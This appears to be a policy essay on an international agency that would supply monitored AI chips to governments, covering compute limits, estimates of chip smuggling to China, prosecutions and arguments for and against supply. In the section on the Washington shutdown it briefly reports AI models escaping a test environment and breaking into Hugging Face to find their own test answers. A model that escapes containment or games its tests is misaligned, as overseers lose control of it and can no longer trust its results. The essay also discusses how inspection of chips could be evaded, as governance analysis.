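Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, falling to an eighth after three years. A model that would have taken the thousand chips 29 days to produce when the agreement began would then take them under four days. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's drafts leave unmonitored, would need seven and a half months instead of five years. To keep the same standard, the agency would have to cut its limit to an eighth and inspect eight times as often. The lower limit would also catch more harmless work, such as training translation models.

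Scher and colleagues would deal with this by also restricting research into better algorithms. A supply agency could not restrict that research in the rest of the world, and its recipients could read what was published. The supply agreement should therefore let technical staff revise the limit every year without renegotiating the treaty.

Training limits also don't restrict the use of existing models, and running one can take very few chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold and run the model. If a model is good enough to help with cyberattacks, a recipient can start misusing it as soon as the files are downloaded, whereas a state needs months to enrich uranium. To control which models are run, the agency would need to list the ones it permits and check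 daily which ones the cluster has loaded.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best evidence on how easily chips can be diverted comes from smuggling to China, to which the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be roughly a third of China's compute. These figures compare chips by their speed at 8-bit precision and exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers rent.

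Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips have been diverted. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing. The analysts reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gave 530,000. The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate, since it draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud and could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year. It gave 700,000, with an even wider range.

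Other estimates are similar, but the estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI puts CNAS's central figure at about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method in its own black-market calculation.

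Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may arise because customs offices don't always classify goods in the same way.

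New charges suggest that the list of known cases may count some chips twice. The list includes about 141,000 H100-equivalents from the $2.5 billion server case and 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, which Epoch AI treated as separate. On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive had diverted Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) connects the two cases. If both entries describe the same chips, the documented total falls to about 170,000. The first method's estimate would also fall, but the black-market estimate would not.

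### The prosecutions

The prosecutions range from a few hundred old chips to warehouses of servers. In Tampa, the alleged buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. Fortune (2025) reported the original charges, and *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported a guilty plea this December. In Houston, investigators broke up a network that used false shipping papers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reported that two of the accused deny the charges. In Los Angeles, the U.S. Department of Justice charged two people who ran the company ALX Solutions. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the recent arrest of another Californian company owner.

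The $2.5 billion case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company that is not a defendant. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported the first guilty plea in October.

| Case | Quantity | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million worth allegedly diverted to China in about three weeks of 2025 | A broker pleaded guilty, with sentencing in September 2027; a company co-founder pleaded not guilty; a third man is at large |
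| Houston network | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Tampa property company | About 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | A Tampa man pleaded guilty |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s, by Epoch AI's count | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Californian company owner | Over $300 million of servers | Arrested |
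| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

Punishments can be fairly light. Conspiring to break the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

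The cases are also slow. The $510 million worth of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025. The public charges came ten months later, although the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer before then. In ten months, a thousand chips could complete ten training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

### From smugglers to governments

These cases show that people can move advanced chips across borders in large numbers, that buyers will pay well for them, and that paperwork and simple counts don't stop the trade. They are much weaker evidence of how often a government would break an agreement with an agency, because the defendants are brokers and company managers who wanted money. A recipient government would hold a few hundred or a few thousand chips at a known address, and would lose its next delivery if it sold them.

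The agency could also watch its chips much more closely than American officials watch exported ones. CNAS (2025) reports that the enforcement budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security has fallen in real terms while its duties have grown. Applying the smuggling rate to a small, closely inspected programme would therefore probably overstate how many chips would go missing.

A government has powers that a smuggler lacks. It controls the border, the police and the building, and can delay an inspector's visa. It also doesn't need to move the chips, because it can run forbidden work where they are or on other machines. Smuggling figures can't measure either danger. India's use of the CIRUS reactor is a closer precedent, because India kept the reactor where Canada had built it and disputed what the agreement allowed.

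Smuggling is more relevant to theft by individuals. Sixty H100s cost about $1.9 million at 2025 prices, and smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. An underpaid operator in the invented country might steal them without any minister knowing. When inspectors find chips missing, the agency should ask the government to investigate before treating the loss as a breach by the state. If the government opens its customs records and arrests the thief, it is probably innocent. If it keeps the inspectors out for a month, the agency has good reason to stop deliveries.

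## The case for and against supplying hardware

An agency that lends out chips will lose some of them and fail to detect some forbidden work. It is worth creating only if it achieves something that governments couldn't achieve more safely by sharing access to AI models or sending money. Hardly anyone has debated this exact clause. The closest debate is about "benefit sharing", which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits.

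### Arguments for supply

The main political argument for supplying chips is that they would reward states for joining a safety agreement. All states gain if everyone follows common safety rules, but each can gain more by ignoring the rules while the others obey. A state with a small AI industry may also fear that the rules will keep it small. Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on taking part, so that a state loses something by staying out. The agency could also offer chips in return for specific help, such as enforcing export controls. A country that smugglers use as a transit point could help a lot by searching its warehouses, even if it never trains a model.

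However, the states that most need restraining don't need the hardware. Companies in the United States and China design their own chips, and an agency could not tempt either country with a few thousand more. Governments may also doubt that supplies will continue. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023. A government that expects deliveries to stop after a supplier's next election won't give up much for them. Some governments might even start AI projects they don't want just to receive hardware in return for limiting them.

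Other supporters care more about giving poorer states "technological self-determination", the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own values and interests. With their own compute, local developers could study regional diseases and crops, or build systems for places where the internet often fails.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are sceptical because earlier promises of this kind did little to change who held power. Poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research and usually received little of the benefit. Governments also promised that space exploration would serve all humankind, but most countries still have little part in it. Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer poorer states to bargain together, perhaps led by India, which AI companies value as a market. But states that bargain together could also demand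 chips, which would be much harder to take back than a promise once they were in a locked room in the recipient's capital.

Supplying hardware might also draw buyers away from unmonitored chips. Smuggled chips are expensive, so borrowing monitored chips cheaply from the agency should look attractive. But the offer appeals most to buyers with nothing to hide. A government planning a secret project could accept monitored chips for its hospitals and still buy unmonitored ones for the project. Nobody has measured how many buyers would switch.

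The last argument for supplying hardware is that more countries could do safety research. A team in Manila may notice a failure in Tagalog that a Californian company has missed. Chips are most useful for research on open models, whose internal numbers, or weights, anyone can download, examine and alter. To study the strongest closed models, researchers need the developer's permission more than they need hardware. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after negotiating access with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

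### Arguments against supply

Opponents worry that an agency would add to the world's capacity to build dangerous AI. Dennis and colleagues write that this could allow more people to misuse powerful systems and lead more developers to compete at the frontier, where each feels pressure to cut safety testing. In some theoretical models of an AI race, helping a country that is behind improves its chance of winning, which can tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

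The quantities would be small, however. At the growth rate Stanford HAI reports, the world adds more computing capacity in a day than the 27,000 H100-equivalents that $1 billion would buy. Because chips are scarce, most of those the agency bought in the next few years would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Who gets the chips matters more than how many there are, because another 27,000 would change little at a large American company but could give a state with no chips abilities it has never had.

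Inspection may also fail, since even a small cluster can finish a forbidden training run between visits. Supporters can reply that imperfect inspection is better than none, and a state that buys chips privately gets none. That is a good reply when the state has the money and a willing seller, but a poor one for the invented country, which would have no cluster without the agency.

Some people who otherwise favour sharing worry about dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The American rule of November 2026 shows how this could work, whatever its purpose. If an agency later offered chips to Brazil or the four Asian countries on the new list as a reward for joining, it would partly be restoring access they had lost. The safety conditions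 can also defeat the purpose of supply, because a state that must let foreigners monitor its computers has less control over them.

The best reply to the objection about dependence is that hardware creates less of it than the alternatives. Ordinary chips keep working after a quarrel with the supplier, while a remote account may stop working. This reply fails for chips with expiring licences, which are also the chips against which the backdoor objection is strongest. The agency has to choose between chips that are hard for outsiders to switch off and chips that it can switch off itself.

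A more practical objection is that chips age. If the agency bought them before the building was ready and the project then ran eleven months late, as Cassava's did in Africa, they would lose 18% of a five-year working life. Ordering late and leasing would reduce the waste. Chips also remain useful after they fall behind the frontier. A translation model that runs on the cluster in its first year will still run on it in the fifth, though ministers may take less pride in equipment that is far behind everyone else's.

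Many states also lack the electricity and staff to run the hardware. Dennis and colleagues point out that large amounts of compute have limited value without people who can use them, and such people tend to leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, so many would struggle to use whatever the universities built.

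These shortages are a better argument for delaying a delivery than for refusing it. Powering and staffing one small cluster is much easier than connecting a whole country. Poor connections also harm remote access more than local hardware, since a broken undersea cable would cut users off from a foreign data centre but not from a local one. But a government that can't afford both a cluster and better infrastructure would often do better to spend the money on power lines and broadband, which help everybody.

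### Compute, model access or money

Dennis and colleagues compare three things that rich countries and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and the profits. The resources include compute, data, technical staff and knowledge of training methods.

| | Compute | Model access | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can do | Train, adapt and run models it chooses | Use models that others have built | Buy AI, or anything else |
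| How the provider can withdraw it | Close a cloud account; physical chips are hard to recover | Close the account; impossible once the weights are public | Stop future payments |
| Main danger | Forbidden training | Misuse, and dependence on the provider | Broken promises and corruption |
| What else it requires | Electricity, staff and data | Internet access and devices | Institutions that can distribute money fairly |

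The invented country's cluster would cost about $37 million to install and run for five years. Divided equally among its twenty million people, that is less than $2 each, so cash payments would achieve very little. The government could do much more with the whole sum, and might reasonably choose to spend it on clinics instead of the cluster. The same money would also buy about 31,000 people a five-year subscription to a leading chatbot, at the January 2025 price of $20 a month. In the poorest countries, a year's subscription at that price cost at least a fifth of an average person's annual income.

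Access to AI models would probably bring most people the benefits of AI sooner than chips would. They don't need to build an AI system to use one, and anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model without an agency's help. A provider can also add safeguards to a remote model and watch for misuse. Chips are better for work that the provider doesn't support or that has to stay in the country.

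Sharing profits involves fewer security risks but depends heavily on the donors' willingness to give. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Companies have little reason to make such a promise, and their shareholders might object. Governments could tax the profits and spend the money on aid, but their own voters would also want the money.

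Dennis and colleagues would begin with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services, because these are useful and carry little risk. They doubt that leading AI states would buy chips for other governments, and think shared pools or subsidies for particular developers are more feasible. Sam Manning, one of their report's main authors, said on a Lawfare podcast that sharing resources or models would "contrast with a lot of other incentives".

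The Oxford framework by Adan and colleagues combines technology transfer and non-proliferation with redistribution of economic gains. A supply agency's treaty could apply this idea by guaranteeing each member a certain value of help and letting the agency decide how much of it should be hardware. A state that failed the security test would get money or model access instead of nothing. The arrangement becomes harder to manage as recipients become more skilled, because a team that has learned to train modest models well is also closer to training forbidden ones.

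### The model that Washington switched off

Events in the summer of 2026 seemed to strengthen the case for owning hardware. *Access is Not Safety*, an Uppsala University essay by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that on 2 June Anthropic gave ENISA and NATO access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. According to the essay, access returned when the government lifted the order on 1 July.

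The order was real, but the account of ENISA's access appears to be wrong. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, which was 9 June, a week after the date in the essay. ENISA received it only in September, three months after selected partners, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026), so it could not have lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey may have meant an earlier model or an offer of access.

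The shutdown was also broader than the essay suggests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and also covered Fable 5, a model with hundreds of millions of users. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company had an interest in minimising the problem. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day.

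The essay's broader warning about dependence still holds after these corrections. Europeans who used Fable 5 did lose it overnight, and ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5. In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

But the episode is weak evidence for supplying chips, because the Americans withdrew a model rather than hardware. A thousand chips in ENISA's own building would not have given it Mythos 5, since Anthropic does not publish the weights. Local chips would have protected a hospital that ran an open model on them. A hospital that used Fable 5 over the internet could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Switching would have been inconvenient, but much cheaper than buying a cluster.

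Sudden political decisions could also disable supplied chips. Chips that needed a new licence from an American official every week would have stopped working during the eighteen-day ban, while chips with a monthly licence issued on 12 June would have worked throughout. A recipient that wants protection from such decisions should therefore ask for chips that have long licences or need none, but either would reduce the agency's ability to stop misuse.

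Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to foreign models is not enough, because a state that only uses them has no say in how developers train and control them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to their own test. Access to those models would not have made a country like Sweden safer from such failures. The essay therefore proposes that mid-sized countries pool their compute, energy, staff and data to build frontier models together. A supply agency with training limits like MIRI's could not support this plan, because it would forbid building those models.

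The two researchers admit that a partnership does not make chips, and that Europe has about a tenth as much AI compute in operation as the United States. They hope that new methods of training one model across distant data centres will let Europe combine the compute it has, though these methods remain unproven at the largest scale.

If they do work, countries could get around a supply agency's limits on cluster size. The agency might have given 27 countries a thousand chips each so that no single cluster could train a forbidden model quickly. If the clusters were linked without delays, they would reach 10^24 operations in about 26 hours. Each country's log would show only a day of heavy use, so inspectors would have to compare logs and network traffic between countries.

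### Which criticisms of the nuclear comparison apply

Some critics think any agency modelled on the IAEA is a mistake. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI is essentially software with many uses, while a bomb requires special materials that leave measurable traces. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no ingredient that a group of suppliers can reliably keep from everyone else. It also argues that AI gains value gradually as it improves, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

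An agency can count chips, so the point about software applies much more to trained models than to a supply clause. The missing traces are a bigger problem. Logs, meters and attestations can replace some of that evidence, but only if the recipient can't falsify them.

The objection about suppliers could undermine the main political argument for the clause, because chips are a good reward only while states have trouble getting them elsewhere. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and notes that better algorithms may reduce the need for advanced chips. If open models on ordinary hardware can do most of what governments want, few states will accept inspectors in return for better hardware.

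Access to the agency's hardware would be valuable now, because buyers who turn to smugglers or Huawei usually pay more for the same computing power, but it may be worth much less by the time a treaty takes effect. A subsidy would keep some of its value even in a competitive market, because poor states might still be unable to afford the hardware.

AI has many uses, which makes chips a better reward than reactors but also harder to control. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while almost any ministry could use a computing cluster. For the same reason, a promise of "peaceful use" would rule out very little. AI's value also rises gradually with computing power, so the theft of sixty chips is far less alarming than the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb, but recipients will dispute any line between permitted and forbidden training.

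Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-in at Hugging Face makes loss of control look less hypothetical than it did then, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe will happen. If the risk were small, training limits would be hard to justify, and governments could give away chips as ordinary development aid without an inspection agency.

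Both groups of critics would learn more from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. These are good models for testing AI products, but they offer little help with a supply clause because they don't lend dangerous equipment to governments. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* finds a narrower parallel in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also sees some value in nuclear concepts and warns that an unrestrained race would spread unsafe technology. An agency can borrow seals or re-export rules from the nuclear system without assuming that chips behave like uranium.

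### Three assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about whether supplying hardware changes which states join. Suppose a state owns 3,000 uninspected chips, and the agency offers to lend it 1,000 more if it opens all 4,000 to inspectors. Suppose also that inspection restricts half of any member's chips to permitted work. The loan then reduces the number of chips free for forbidden work from 3,000 to 2,000 if the state would otherwise have stayed out, but raises it from 1,500 to 2,000 if the state would have joined anyway.

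The agency could learn which states would join without hardware by seeing which ones join before any chips are available, or by offering some applicants money instead. Asking applicants is less reliable, because each has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance to join without hardware. A state that refuses every substitute may badly need hardware, or it may want to use it in ways that inspectors would object to.

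People also disagree about whether supplied chips replace other chips or add to them. Suppose ten states would each have bought 1,000 unmonitored chips, and the agency lends each of them 1,000. Let r be the share of those purchases that the states cancel, and c the share of the lent chips that inspection keeps to permitted work. The number of chips free for forbidden work falls only if:

r + c > 1

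If six states cancel their purchases and inspection controls 70% of the lent chips, the number of uncontrolled chips falls from 10,000 to 7,000. If only two cancel, it rises to 11,000. The agency could discourage purchases by requiring recipients to declare every one and lending them less when they buy more, though this would not stop secret purchases.

The value of c depends on whether anyone can check what the chips are doing. It could be high for a small cluster with daily attestations, protected logs and a short list of approved models. It could be close to zero if a government controls the building, forges the records and delays the inspectors. No agency has tried supplying such hardware, so any figure is a guess. A trial in which a friendly government secretly attempted forbidden jobs on a lent cluster would give a much better estimate.

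The hypothetical country would not have bought any chips, so the loan would not replace any purchases. Unless inspection is perfect, lending the country a cluster can only increase the number of chips available for forbidden work. The case for the loan depends on what the universities would achieve with the cluster and whether the government would have accepted the safety rules without the loan.
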